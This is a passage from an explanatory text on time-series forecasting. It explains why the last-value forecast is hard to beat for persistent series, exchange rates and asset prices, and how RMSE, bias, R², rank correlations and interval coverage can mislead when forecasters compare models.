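The last value's errors still averaged closer to zero than the training mean's, because large errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled. Ten years ahead, its median absolute bias was 0.31 times that of the training mean. The last value was 101% worse than the training mean when measured by squared errors but 43% worse when measured by absolute errors, so a minority of very large misses accounted for much of its high RMSE.

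For the highly persistent series, both the AR(1) and the last value had an RMSE about 30% below that of the mean at ten years. The last value was the best model in 48% of the comparisons and the AR(1) in 26%. The two forecasts were often identical because Lunsford and West corrected the estimate of φ for bias and used the last value in place of the AR(1) whenever the corrected estimate was one or more. For long-term interest rates, the median corrected estimate was 1.00, so this happened about half the time.

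At 50 years, the mean had the lowest RMSE in 59% of the comparisons, even for these persistent series. This is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the forecasts overlap heavily. A typical series gave 53 forecasts at this horizon, but they cover only two separate 50-year periods, compared with about ten separate ten-year periods at the ten-year horizon.

The AR(1) was more useful for forecast intervals than for point forecasts. On the less persistent series, its ten-year intervals contained the outcome 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the mean, although the two had equal RMSEs. The mean's intervals were too narrow because their formula treats the years as independent, and a ten-year average varies more when bad years tend to come together. One of the models based on slow cycles also used the sample mean as its point forecast, but its wider intervals contained the outcome 64%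 of the time. The last value's intervals were too wide, at 6.6 times the length of the mean's.

Lunsford and West conclude that no single model suits all variables. At horizons of 10 and 25 years, the AR(1) gave reasonably accurate intervals for the less persistent variables, and the last value gave reasonably accurate intervals for the highly persistent ones. No model gave accurate intervals at 50 years. A forecaster in 1918 would have had some trouble applying these results, because Lunsford and West grouped the variables by persistence using estimates from the whole period.

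### Which series favour an ARMA model?

As theory implies, an ARMA model adds little when a series is close to white noise, as many share returns are, or to a random walk, as many exchange rates are. This explains much of the models' record against simple forecasts.

In the first M-competition, complex methods did best on data for national economies, and simple methods did much better on data for firms and their products. A likely reason is that totals are less noisy than their parts, as in the marketplace's spending data. The groups were small (35 national series and 33 from firms), and Box-Jenkins did not differ significantly from exponential smoothing in either group.

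A competition's averages also depend on its mix of series. Newbold pointed out in Armstrong and Lusk's collection that nobody can draw a random sample of all time series, so formal inference from a competition to other series is impossible. Robert Fildes, one of the competition's authors, replied that agricultural experiments don't use random fields or random bags of fertilizer either, and researchers still learn from them. His reply is fair if the new series resembles those in the competition, but not if the average combines groups that behave differently. In Lunsford and West's ten-year forecasts, the last value was the best model in 18% of comparisons overall, but in 3% for the less persistent series and 48% for the highly persistent ones.

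Results also vary within a group. For the highly persistent series, the AR(1)'s median RMSE at ten years was 29% below that of the mean, but in a quarter of the comparisons the reduction was less than 16%. An analyst with one such series can expect the AR(1) to improve on the mean, but can't rely on the size of the improvement.

A method's average accuracy on similar series may be a better guide than a test on the series itself, because a small advantage can take hundreds of forecasts to detect and few series have that many observations to hold out. An analyst with only 20 test points would do better to start with a method that has worked on series of similar persistence and frequency, at a similar forecast horizon, and to switch only if there is strong evidence from the new series.

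How much the average matters also depends on how many series the forecaster has. Fildes had in mind inventory systems that forecast thousands of products every week, where attention to each one would cost more than it saved. Such a firm is affected by the average error across its products, so a method that is more accurate on average is the right choice even if it is less accurate for many of them. Newbold was thinking of a forecaster with one important problem, and wanted journals to publish detailed case studies instead of more competitions. That forecaster can plot the data, look for outliers and find out what caused them before choosing a tentative model, which Andersen's software did not allow.

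## Why is the last value so hard to beat for exchange rates and asset prices?

Traders buy a currency or share they expect to rise, so its price already reflects most of what anyone can predict. The next change comes mainly from news, so an ARMA model fitted to past prices can predict very little of it. A 1983 study found that the last value is a strong baseline for exchange rates, and four decades of attempts to overturn that result have had only scattered success.

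### The Meese and Rogoff test

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, forecast the dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound and a trade-weighted average of ten currencies. Their monthly data ran from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. They first fitted each model to the 45 months up to November 1976 and forecast 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They then added one month of data at a time, re-estimating every model and forecasting again, until the end of the sample. Neely and Sarno (2002), in their review *How Well Do Monetary Fundamentals Forecast Exchange Rates?*, say that Meese and Rogoff also dropped the oldest month each time, although the original paper mentions only adding the new one.

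Three of the models were structural, meaning they explained the exchange rate by economic conditions in the two countries: money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and, in one model, trade balances. A forecaster using such a model would have to forecast these variables too. Meese and Rogoff instead gave the models the actual future values, so that errors in forecasting these variables could not explain a bad exchange-rate forecast.

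The models still didn't beat the last value. The table shows their RMSEs, which are roughly percentages because the models forecast the logarithm of the exchange rate. In these versions, price levels replace money supplies and incomes.

| Dollar rate | Months ahead | Last value | Flexible prices | Sticky prices | Sticky prices and trade balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
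| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Trade-weighted | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The best any structural model did here was to tie with the last value, when forecasting the yen one month ahead. The main versions, which used money supplies, did no better.

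Meese and Rogoff also tried six ways of forecasting each rate from its own past, which are closer to an ARMA model. They applied them to raw, detrended, seasonally adjusted and differenced data. None beat the last value for the mark at any horizon. For the yen, an autoregression with few lags, fitted after removing a trend, cut the last value's RMSE by 1.5 points at six months and by 4.8 points, or about a quarter, at twelve. The drift forecast beat the last value by half a point for the pound at six and twelve months but did much worse than it for the yen and the trade-weighted dollar. With so many variants, a few wins by luck are likely, and no method won consistently across currencies.

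The autoregression that Meese and Rogoff reported in detail had a longest lag of N/log N for N observations, which gives about 12 lags for 45 months if the logarithm is natural. By the k/T rule, estimating 13 coefficients from 45 observations raises the MSE by 29% and the RMSE by about 13%, far more than modelling a small departure from a random walk could reduce them. Meese and Rogoff observed that exchange rates probably do not follow a random walk exactly, but that imposing a restriction that is nearly true tends to improve forecasts. Estimation error cannot be the whole explanation, however, because they also tried a criterion that selects short models.

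The errors of the last-value forecast suggest that the yen was the least like a random walk. For a random walk, the twelve-month RMSE should be √12, or about 3.5, times the one-month RMSE. The ratio was 3.9 for the pound, 4.1 for the mark and 4.9 for the yen, so the yen's changes tended to continue in the same direction during these years. The trade-weighted rate had a ratio of 4.3, but it was a monthly average, and averaging a daily random walk would by itself give a ratio of about 4.2. The evidence at twelve months is weak because the test period contains only four separate years.

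In a companion paper, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested whether badly estimated coefficients had caused the structural models' failure. They took ranges of plausible coefficients from economic theory and earlier research and estimated only the constant, again supplying the actual future values of the other variables. The models still forecast worse than the last value at horizons under a year, but the last value's lead was less consistent at longer horizons.

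### What an efficient market implies

If every trader knew the pound would be worth 2% more next week, they would buy it now, and its price would rise until no sure profit remained. In an efficient market, where prices reflect all available information, easily predicted changes disappear this way.

The theory allows the expected change to differ from zero. If American interest rates are three percentage points a year above Japanese rates, investors will hold yen only if they expect the yen to gain about 0.25% a month, leaving aside any reward for risk. But Engel and Wu (2023) note that exchange-rate changes are much more volatile than interest-rate differentials. With the yen's one-month RMSE of 3.70%, correctly forecasting a 0.25% gain would lower the RMSE only to about 3.69%.

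Forecasts based on interest rates have also done poorly against the last value. The forward rate, a price agreed today for a later exchange of currencies, differs from the current rate by the difference between the two countries' interest rates. In Meese and Rogoff's main results, it beat the last value only when forecasting the mark twelve months ahead. They point out that changes in the reward for bearing risk could explain the forward rate's poor record.

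The last value's success does not prove that currency markets are efficient. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, explains that an efficient exchange rate should reflect the relative value of two currencies, given what is known about their economies. But a rate that moved at random, unconnected to either economy, would be just as hard to forecast.

### Why a price driven by fundamentals can look like a random walk

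Charles Engel and Kenneth West offered another explanation in 2005: many standard theories themselves imply that exchange rates are almost unpredictable. In these theories, the exchange rate s depends on current and expected future values of a fundamental f, such as the difference between two countries' money supplies:

s(t) = (1 − b)·[f(t) + b·E f(t+1) + b²·E f(t+2) + ...]

Here E means the value expected today, and the discount factor b sets how much the future matters. With b = 0.5, today's fundamental has half the weight. With b = 0.99, it has only 1%, so the exchange rate depends almost entirely on expectations.

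Rossi (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, gives a short derivation. Suppose that changes in the fundamental follow an AR(1) with no constant, Δf(t) = φ·Δf(t−1) + ε(t). Working out the expected values and taking differences gives

Δs(t) = [(1 − b)·φ·Δf(t−1) + ε(t)] / (1 − bφ)

The first term in the square brackets is the part of the change that a forecaster could have predicted. As b approaches one, this term approaches zero, leaving only the new shock.

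For example, if φ = 0.5, a shock that raises the fundamental by 1 today will be followed by rises of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, bringing the total rise to 2. If b = 0.99, the exchange rate rises by 1.98 at once because traders foresee the later rises, so only 0.02 is left to predict. The next table shows how the advantage of the true model depends on b.

| Discount factor b | Share of the final rise that occurs at once | True model's RMSE reduction against last value |
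|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 0.17% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.002% |

At b = 0.9, a Diebold-Mariano test would need about 3,250 forecasts from the true model for its typical statistic to reach 1.645. An ARMA model that uses only past exchange rates cannot forecast better than the true model. The theory therefore predicts a failure to beat the last value when b is close to one, so such a failure is not evidence against the theory.

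The argument holds only if the fundamental f has no fixed mean to return to, as with a money supply or a price level. If f followed a stationary AR(1), the exchange rate s would follow one with the same φ whatever the discount factor, and a fitted AR(1) could forecast s better than the last value does.

An exchange rate with no connection to fundamentals would be just as unpredictable, so unpredictability alone is not enough evidence for the theory. If traders look ahead, exchange rates should also help to predict fundamentals. Rossi repeated Engel and West's tests of this on quarterly data from 1974 to 2003 for six currencies against the dollar, using six measures of fundamentals. The exchange rate helped to predict the fundamental at the 5% level in 17 of the 36 cases, while the fundamental helped to predict the exchange rate in none.

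Engel and West's other evidence is weaker. They estimated that fundamentals account for about 40% of the variance of exchange-rate changes when b is near one. Rossi found that the plausible range around such estimates generally ran from about 10% to more than 100%. When Rossi replaced the fundamentals with random numbers of the same variance, the random numbers also appeared to explain a sizeable share in several countries. The measure depends only on the sizes of the movements, not on whether they occur together.

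Supplying the structural models with actual future data, as Meese and Rogoff did, may have helped the models less than it seems. According to the theory, exchange rates respond to what traders expect, which may differ from what later happens. Neely and Sarno cite a 2001 study by Faust, Rogers and Wright in which the Federal Reserve's own forecasts of money and output gave better exchange-rate forecasts than the actual values did.

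### Four decades of attempts

Rogoff (1999) reported in *Monetary Models of Dollar/Yen/Euro Nominal Exchange Rates* that researchers had occasionally found periods in which a model noticeably beat the last value, but that these results rarely survived further testing. The most promising work had moved to horizons of several years. Nelson Mark found in 1995 that the gap between an exchange rate and a value based on money and output helped to predict changes up to four years ahead. Lutz Kilian then tested the same data by resampling and found no significant evidence of this. Mark's forecasts covered only two separate four-year periods, because they began in 1984 and his data ended in 1991.

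Whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, horizon, sample, model and test, according to Rossi's 2013 survey. The best results came from linear models with few estimated parameters. The most successful predictors were countries' net foreign assets and Taylor-rule variables, such as inflation and output, which central banks consider when they set interest rates. Models based on money supplies or relative prices had no success at horizons under two or three years. Even the successful predictors usually worked only for some countries and for short periods. Rossi found that the random walk without drift was the hardest baseline to beat.

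A more recent meta-analysis of 8,413 reported forecast errors finds that linear models based on relative prices do beat the last value, and that longer horizons and more frequent data improve the results. Rossi, by contrast, found no clear pattern across models in which horizons worked best, and no apparent effect of data frequency. A meta-analysis can also be biased if researchers try many models and report only the ones that worked.

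Machine learning has not made the last value much easier to beat. *Virtue or Mirage?* (Kılıç, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper revised in June 2026, tests a method that turns a few economic variables into 12,000 nonlinear predictors and shrinks their coefficients strongly towards zero to limit overfitting. Kılıç uses it to forecast eight currencies against the dollar one month at a time, training on the latest 12, 60 or 120 months.

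Compared with an ordinary regression on the same variables, the method cut the MSE by up to 97% with short training windows. This reflects the weakness of the regression, which has to estimate several coefficients from 12 observations, more than the value of complexity. Shrinking the coefficients pulls each forecast towards a change of zero, which is the last-value forecast. The method forecast significantly better than the last value for three of the eight currencies (the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the yen) with Taylor-rule variables, and only for the yen with traditional monetary ones. On average across the eight currencies, it did worse than the last value in every training window.

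Kılıç then varied the amount of shrinkage over its whole feasible range, and no setting beat the last value on average. The estimated best setting was at least a trillion times stronger than the one used for stock returns, which amounts to forecasting no change.

A portfolio that traded on forecasts from the Taylor-rule variables earned an annual Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) of nearly 0.40 with the longest training window, but the gain became insignificant once Kılıç added a constant to the model. Without a constant, the other coefficients had absorbed each currency's average drift, so much of the apparent skill at predicting direction came from assuming that each currency's trend would continue.

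### Does the RMSE favour the last value?

Some critics attribute the difficulty to how forecast accuracy is measured. In *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, Moosa and Burns (2015) argue that models should be expected to lose to the last value in any comparison based only on the size of the errors. The last value's error is the change in the exchange rate, which is usually small from one period to the next. Moosa and Burns also cite simulations in which a model's RMSE rose faster than the last value's as prices became more volatile.

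A good model can beat the last value even when changes are small. Suppose each month's change is a predictable part of either +0.5 or −0.5, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The last value has an MSE of 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. A model that knows the predictable part has an MSE of 9, so its RMSE is 1.4% lower. More noise would narrow the percentage gap but could not reverse it. A model whose RMSE rises faster than the last value's must be adding errors of its own.

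Moosa and Burns have a stronger case when they say that other measures can rank the forecasts differently. Suppose the predictable part is +0.5 or −0.5, and another model always gets its sign right but forecasts +2 or −2. Its MSE is 9 + 1.5² = 11.25, and its RMSE is 10% above the last value's. Yet it predicts the same direction as the accurate model every time, so both are right about 57% of the time, and a trader who bought or sold a fixed amount on each signal would earn the same from either. In the best mixture with the last value, this model's weight w* is only 0.25, below the 0.5 it needs to beat the last value on its own. The forecaster could correct the fault behind its high RMSE by dividing its predictions by four, which would turn it into the accurate model.

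Similarly, the yen forecasts that 42 companies supplied between 1985 and 1996 had a higher mean squared error than the last value, but trading on them would typically have earned more than trading on the random walk. The profits were small relative to how much they varied.

Moosa and Burns also fault Meese and Rogoff for not testing whether the differences in RMSE were significant. Such a test would be needed to show that the last value was significantly better than the models. But Meese and Rogoff mainly concluded that the models were not significantly better than the last value, and a test could not overturn that conclusion for a model with a higher RMSE. The omission matters more for the few variants that had a lower RMSE than the last value.

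### Stock returns and the historical mean

Stock market studies usually forecast returns instead of prices, and their baseline is the average past return. Ignoring dividends, the return is the change in the log price, so this baseline is the drift forecast for the log price.

Drift matters more for shares than for currencies because shares have earned a sizeable average return. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson's 2008 paper puts the monthly Sharpe ratio of US shares since 1871 at 0.108. Estimating the drift of a random walk improves forecasts once the average change exceeds σ/√(T−1), where σ is the standard deviation of the changes and T is the number of observations. At this Sharpe ratio, that takes about 87 months of data. With a longer history, the average past excess return should forecast better than zero.

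In 2008, Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested the best-known predictors of how much the return on US shares exceeds the interest rate on safe assets. Few predicted new data better than the historical mean did. On annual data, the ratio of dividends to prices had an out-of-sample R² of about −2%, which means its MSE was about 2% higher than the mean's. A regression on all the predictors fitted the past best, but its out-of-sample R² was about −139%, so its MSE was more than twice the mean's. Goyal and Welch concluded that these models would not have helped an investor to time the market.

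Campbell and Thompson replied that some of the predictors work out of sample under sensible restrictions. They set a coefficient to zero when its sign contradicted theory, and set any negative forecast of the excess return to zero. Both rules limit the effect of estimation error. With these restrictions, one predictor, a smoothed ratio of earnings to prices, had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%.

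An R² of 0.43% reduces RMSE by only 0.2%, and a Diebold-Mariano test would need about 2,500 months, or more than 200 years, before its typical statistic reached 1.645. Campbell and Thompson showed that such a small improvement can still be valuable. For an investor who weighs average return against variance, the proportional gain in average return is roughly the R² divided by the squared Sharpe ratio. Dividing 0.43% by 1.2% gives a gain of more than a third before trading costs, assuming that the predictability is real and will last.

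Goyal, Welch and Zafirov have since tested 29 newer predictors, from 26 papers published after the 2008 study, on data through 2021. More than a third were no longer significant even on the data used to fit them. Of the rest, half performed poorly out of sample, and only a small number did reasonably well both in sample and out of sample.

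## What does a win or a loss on RMSE show about skill?

If a model has a lower RMSE than the last-value forecast, it was more accurate on the test dates. That result alone does not show that the model will be more accurate next year, that it has found a real pattern in the series, or that using it would improve anyone's decisions.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model was more accurate on this test set | The two RMSEs, provided both forecasts covered the same dates and used the same information |
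| It will be more accurate in future | A significant average advantage that has lasted into the most recent data |
| It has found real structure | A Clark-West or full-sample test, and no similar result on data that lack the structure |
| Its forecasts are useful | What errors cost the person who uses the forecasts |

A loss to the last value doesn't show that a series is a random walk. The mean may have shifted, or the model may have had too few data. For example, an AR(1) with φ = 0.95 and only 50 training observations describes real structure but has a higher expected error than the last value.

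### High scores without any modelling

R² can be high on a persistent series even when the forecaster has done nothing. The last value has an MSE of 2V(1 − ρ(1)) and the mean has an MSE of V, so the R² of the last value is

1 − 2(1 − ρ(1)) = 2ρ(1) − 1

When ρ(1) is 0.95, this is 0.90. The table compares it with the R² of the true model when the series is an AR(1).

| ρ(1) | R² of last value | R² of true AR(1) | R² of true AR(1) with the last value as baseline |
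|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.9025 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9801 | 0.005 |

A model with an R² of 0.88 has probably lost to the last value if ρ(1) is 0.95. A reader who knows the autocorrelation can check this without seeing the data. A high correlation between forecasts and actual values is even easier to get than a high R², because the correlation stays the same if every forecast is 10 units too high.

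Plots of one-step forecasts have the same weakness, since the last-value forecast is the series moved one step to the right. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest plotting the actual values against the forecasts, which removes the time axis. On a persistent series the points will still lie close to the diagonal, so plotting actual changes against predicted changes is better. The last-value forecast always predicts no change, so its points form a vertical line. A model's points slope upwards only if it predicts some of the changes.

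A visible lag does not prove that a model is bad. When the data come from an AR(1) with φ = 0.95, even the true model's forecasts follow the series one step behind, and on a plot they are almost impossible to tell from the last-value forecasts.

### A blind test on index futures

Forecasts can look skilful on several measures and still lose to the last value, as a study from November 2026 shows. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested five pretrained models (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex) on futures contracts that follow two American share indices, the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500. Without further training, each model forecast the return over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes from the latest 400 one-minute observations.

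Upadhyay also tried four forms of input: prices, returns, returns divided by recent volatility, and observations spaced by trading volume instead of time. With five models, four horizons and two markets, this made 160 comparisons. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan in advance and opened the blind data, which ran from January 2025 to spring 2026, only once. To count as a win, a model needed a mean absolute error at least 0.5% below that of the no-change forecast, with a 95% interval entirely in the model's favor.

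None of the 160 comparisons met this standard. The best model's error was 0.7% higher than that of the no-change forecast, and all 160 intervals lay entirely on the side of higher error. Some models' training data may have included part of the blind period, which would have helped them. The models also won none of 120 comparisons on a further 39 days from September and October 2026, after every model had been released.

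Part of the problem was that the forecasts were too large. On earlier data, Upadhyay rescaled each forecast made from returns by the factor that worked best in hindsight. The lowest error after rescaling was 0.35% below that of the no-change forecast, short of the required 0.5%. Wrong scaling therefore accounted for most of the excess error, but even the rescaled forecasts contained almost no information about direction.

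The models looked much better on other measures. The correlation between predicted and actual prices was at least 0.9996 for every model, but it was even higher for the no-change forecast. The Nasdaq contract typically moved about 0.12% in 30 minutes, which is tiny compared with how much its price changed over two years. Nearly all of the correlation therefore came from the current price, which every forecast contains.

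A rank measure was more misleading. For each day, Upadhyay ranked the forecasts made at successive times, ranked the returns that followed, and correlated the two rankings. Kronos-small, a model pretrained on financial data, had an average correlation of 0.19 at 30 minutes, although its mean absolute error was 72% higher than that of the no-change forecast. A trivial rule that always predicts a move back to the average of the last 400 minutes scored 0.35.

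Such a rule can score well even on a random walk. For example, a rule might give a higher forecast when the price is lower. If the price rises from 100 to 102 between two forecast times in one day, the earlier time has the higher forecast. It also has the larger return on average, because the next move after the rise averages zero. If the price falls to 98 instead, the later time has the higher forecast and, on average, the larger return. The rule tends to rank the two returns correctly in both cases, although it can't predict either move in advance.

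To measure this effect, Upadhyay gave every one-minute return a random sign, which removes any predictable direction. The rule still scored 0.33, about 95% of its score on the real data. Ranking the forecasts from all days together removed the apparent skill, and the rule's correlation fell to −0.03.

One model, the pretrained Moirai 2.0, did pass a test that Upadhyay had set in advance for forecasting the size of price movements. Its loss five minutes ahead on the Nasdaq contract was 2.9% lower than that of HAR, a standard regression on past volatility. But its input was returns divided by a weighted average of recent volatility, and that average, used alone as the forecast, had a loss 4.5% lower than HAR's. The gain therefore came from the average, and Moirai made the forecast slightly worse.

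### What could the futures test have detected?

A result of 0 out of 160 means little if the test would have missed a real signal. Upadhyay therefore planted signals of known strength in artificial data. The series kept the sizes of real one-minute returns, but each return repeated the previous one's sign with a fixed probability. At 50% the direction is unpredictable, and at 80% a rise usually follows a rise.

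Each method then made 2,000 forecasts for each of 11 such series. A detection required a lower mean absolute error than the no-change forecast, a significant Diebold-Mariano test on squared errors, and a significant positive rank correlation. The table shows detections out of 11 for the Nasdaq data. The oracle uses the process that generates the signs, and ridge is a simple regression fitted to the same kind of series.

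| Chance of repeating the sign | Minutes ahead | Oracle | Ridge | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 5 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When the chance was below about 60%, even the oracle rarely passed, so the study can't rule out a weak signal in real returns. A trader couldn't expect to find a signal nearly as strong as a 70% or 80% chance.

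The pretrained models did better than their detection counts suggest. With the 80% signal, TiRex and Chronos-2 had average errors 2 to 3% below no-change at five minutes, though they usually failed the squared-error test. At 30 minutes, their errors were 7 to 12% above no-change, while the oracle's were about 1% below. Longer horizons are harder because the signal fades quickly. After a typical one-minute move, the expected move in the same direction is 0.6 times as large in the next minute, 0.36 times in the minute after, and so on, for a total of at most 1.5 times the original move. Most of that total comes within five minutes, but the noise keeps growing with the horizon.

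The comparison with ridge is uneven because ridge was trained on series with the same planted pattern and the pretrained models were not. The oracle better shows what the test could detect.

An analyst can run the same check on an ARMA comparison by simulating series with the autocorrelation of interest and repeating the whole procedure on each one. With φ = 0.9 and 60 one-step forecasts, even the true AR(1) model would significantly beat the last value only about 22% of the time.

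### An average error near zero

Forecasters often report bias, the average error, alongside the RMSE, but a forecast without skill can easily have low bias. Lunsford and West find that when a series is stationary, the last-value forecast generally has a tenth to a half of the bias of a suitable model.

For an AR(1) with φ = 0.5 and a shock variance of one, the true model's average error, or bias, over 100 one-step forecasts is the average of 100 independent shocks, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. The last value's errors largely cancel, so their average has a standard deviation of only 0.016. The last value's bias is therefore typically about a sixth as large, although its RMSE is 15% higher. With four times as many forecasts, the true model's typical bias would halve, while the last value's would fall to a quarter.

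Lunsford and West found the same pattern in US inflation and in the growth of GDP per head, labour productivity and the money supply. They used the last value and an AR(2) to forecast averages over periods from one quarter to ten years. The last value had the smaller bias in 84% of 96 comparisons but the smaller RMSE in 1%. Its median bias was 0.3 times that of the AR(2), and its median RMSE was 1.9 times as large. For productivity growth, however, the two methods had similar bias.

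An average error near zero can also hide long runs of errors in the same direction. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, examines forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. The errors largely cancelled, so a standard test found no evidence of bias, with p-values of about 0.8. Repeating the test in moving windows gave clear evidence of bias in both.

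### Advantages that last for only part of the test

The RMSE for a whole test can also hide changes in relative accuracy over time. Suppose the last value has the same MSE in both halves of a 100-month test, while an ARMA model's MSE is 30% lower than that in the first half and 10% higher in the second. The model's MSE is 10% lower overall, but if the pattern of the second half continues, the last value is the better forecast for next month.

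Giacomini and Rossi (2007) proposed the fluctuation test for such cases in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*. The analyst computes a statistic like Diebold and Mariano's over a moving window, such as forecasts 1 to 30, then 2 to 31. If the statistic crosses a boundary in any window, the analyst concludes that the two methods were not equally accurate throughout. The boundary has to allow for testing many windows, since one of them may look unusual by chance.

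Rossi applied the test to monthly forecasts of the pound against the dollar. Over the whole period, the random walk had a slightly lower error (0.0245) than a model based on the two countries' interest rates (0.0249). The test showed that the interest-rate model was significantly better in the mid-1980s, but not afterwards. Discovering this decades later helps a forecaster little, and Rossi notes that such changes are hardest to detect at the end of the sample, when they matter most.

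One method may overtake the other once and stay ahead, for example when a shift in the mean ruins an ARMA model's forecasts. Giacomini and Rossi propose a more suitable test for this case in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*. A newer alternative, from *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026), controls its false-positive rate even if the analyst doesn't know how the forecaster estimated the model.

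A model can forecast better than a benchmark in some periods but not others, even if its coefficients never change. For example, an AR(1) gains little over the mean in years when the series stays close to the mean. Rossi therefore recommends testing forecast accuracy directly instead of looking for breaks in the coefficients.

The length of the training window can also change which forecast wins. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, point out that most studies report only one window, such as 120 months in one exchange-rate study and 216 in another. A researcher may find a false win by trying many windows and reporting the best, or miss a real advantage by picking a single window arbitrarily.

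One remedy is to run the test for every window size from 15% to 85% of the sample, then use the largest or the average statistic with critical values that account for trying many windows. This method gave stronger evidence for economic models of exchange rates than earlier studies had found, and several of the gains came from short windows. A significant result with the largest statistic means that the model forecast better with at least one window, but the forecaster still has to decide which window to use next.

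### Prediction intervals

A model can improve on the last value more in its prediction intervals than in its point forecasts. For an AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and a shock variance of one, the true model's RMSE at 20 steps is 25% below that of the last value, but its 95% interval is half as wide, at plus or minus 4.5 rather than 9.0. The wider interval comes from the usual random-walk formula, which assumes that errors keep growing with the horizon. This nominal 95% interval would contain the outcome about 99.7% of the time.

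Checking intervals takes many forecasts. With 20 independent test points, a 95% interval should miss about once. But an interval that is too narrow and misses 15% of the time would still miss three times or fewer in about 65% of such tests.

Correct coverage on average may not be enough either. In Rossi's data, the ranges that professional forecasters gave for US output growth generally contained the outcome in normal times but were too optimistic in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09. A company that used these ranges to set its cash reserves would have held too little for those recessions.

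### When does a difference in RMSE matter to a decision?

The value of a forecast depends on what its user does with it. Suppose a shop loses $4 for each sale it misses and $1 for each item left unsold, and its forecast errors are normally distributed. The shop minimizes its expected cost by ordering the forecast plus 0.84 times the RMSE. Ordering exactly the forecast raises that cost by 42%. Switching from the last value to a model with a 2.5% lower RMSE reduces the cost by only 2.5%, so the shop gains far more from using the error distribution correctly than from the better point forecast.

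The same 2.5% may be worth a great deal to a larger user. If an electricity company's forecasts miss by an average of 200 megawatt-hours each hour, and each megawatt-hour of error costs $50, a 2.5% improvement saves about $2.2 million a year. But a shop that buys in boxes of 100 and sells about 150 items a week will order two boxes whether the forecast is 130 or 170, so cutting the RMSE from 20 to 10 would seldom change the order.

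A statistically significant signal can also be useless in practice. In Upadhyay's study, Kronos-small's forecasts of the next day's Nasdaq return had a rank correlation of 0.12 with the outcomes over 349 blind sessions (p = 0.015). Trading one small contract in the predicted direction earned $4,682, while holding the contract earned $13,587. In the later sample, the rank correlation was −0.01.

A model that fails to beat the no-change forecast on RMSE may still be profitable. Upadhyay calculated how much a trader might have earned by following the direction of each intraday forecast. In 60% of the Nasdaq comparisons, the upper end of the 95% interval for the average gain per trade was above the cost of trading. The data were too noisy to rule out a profitable signal, but they gave no good evidence of one.
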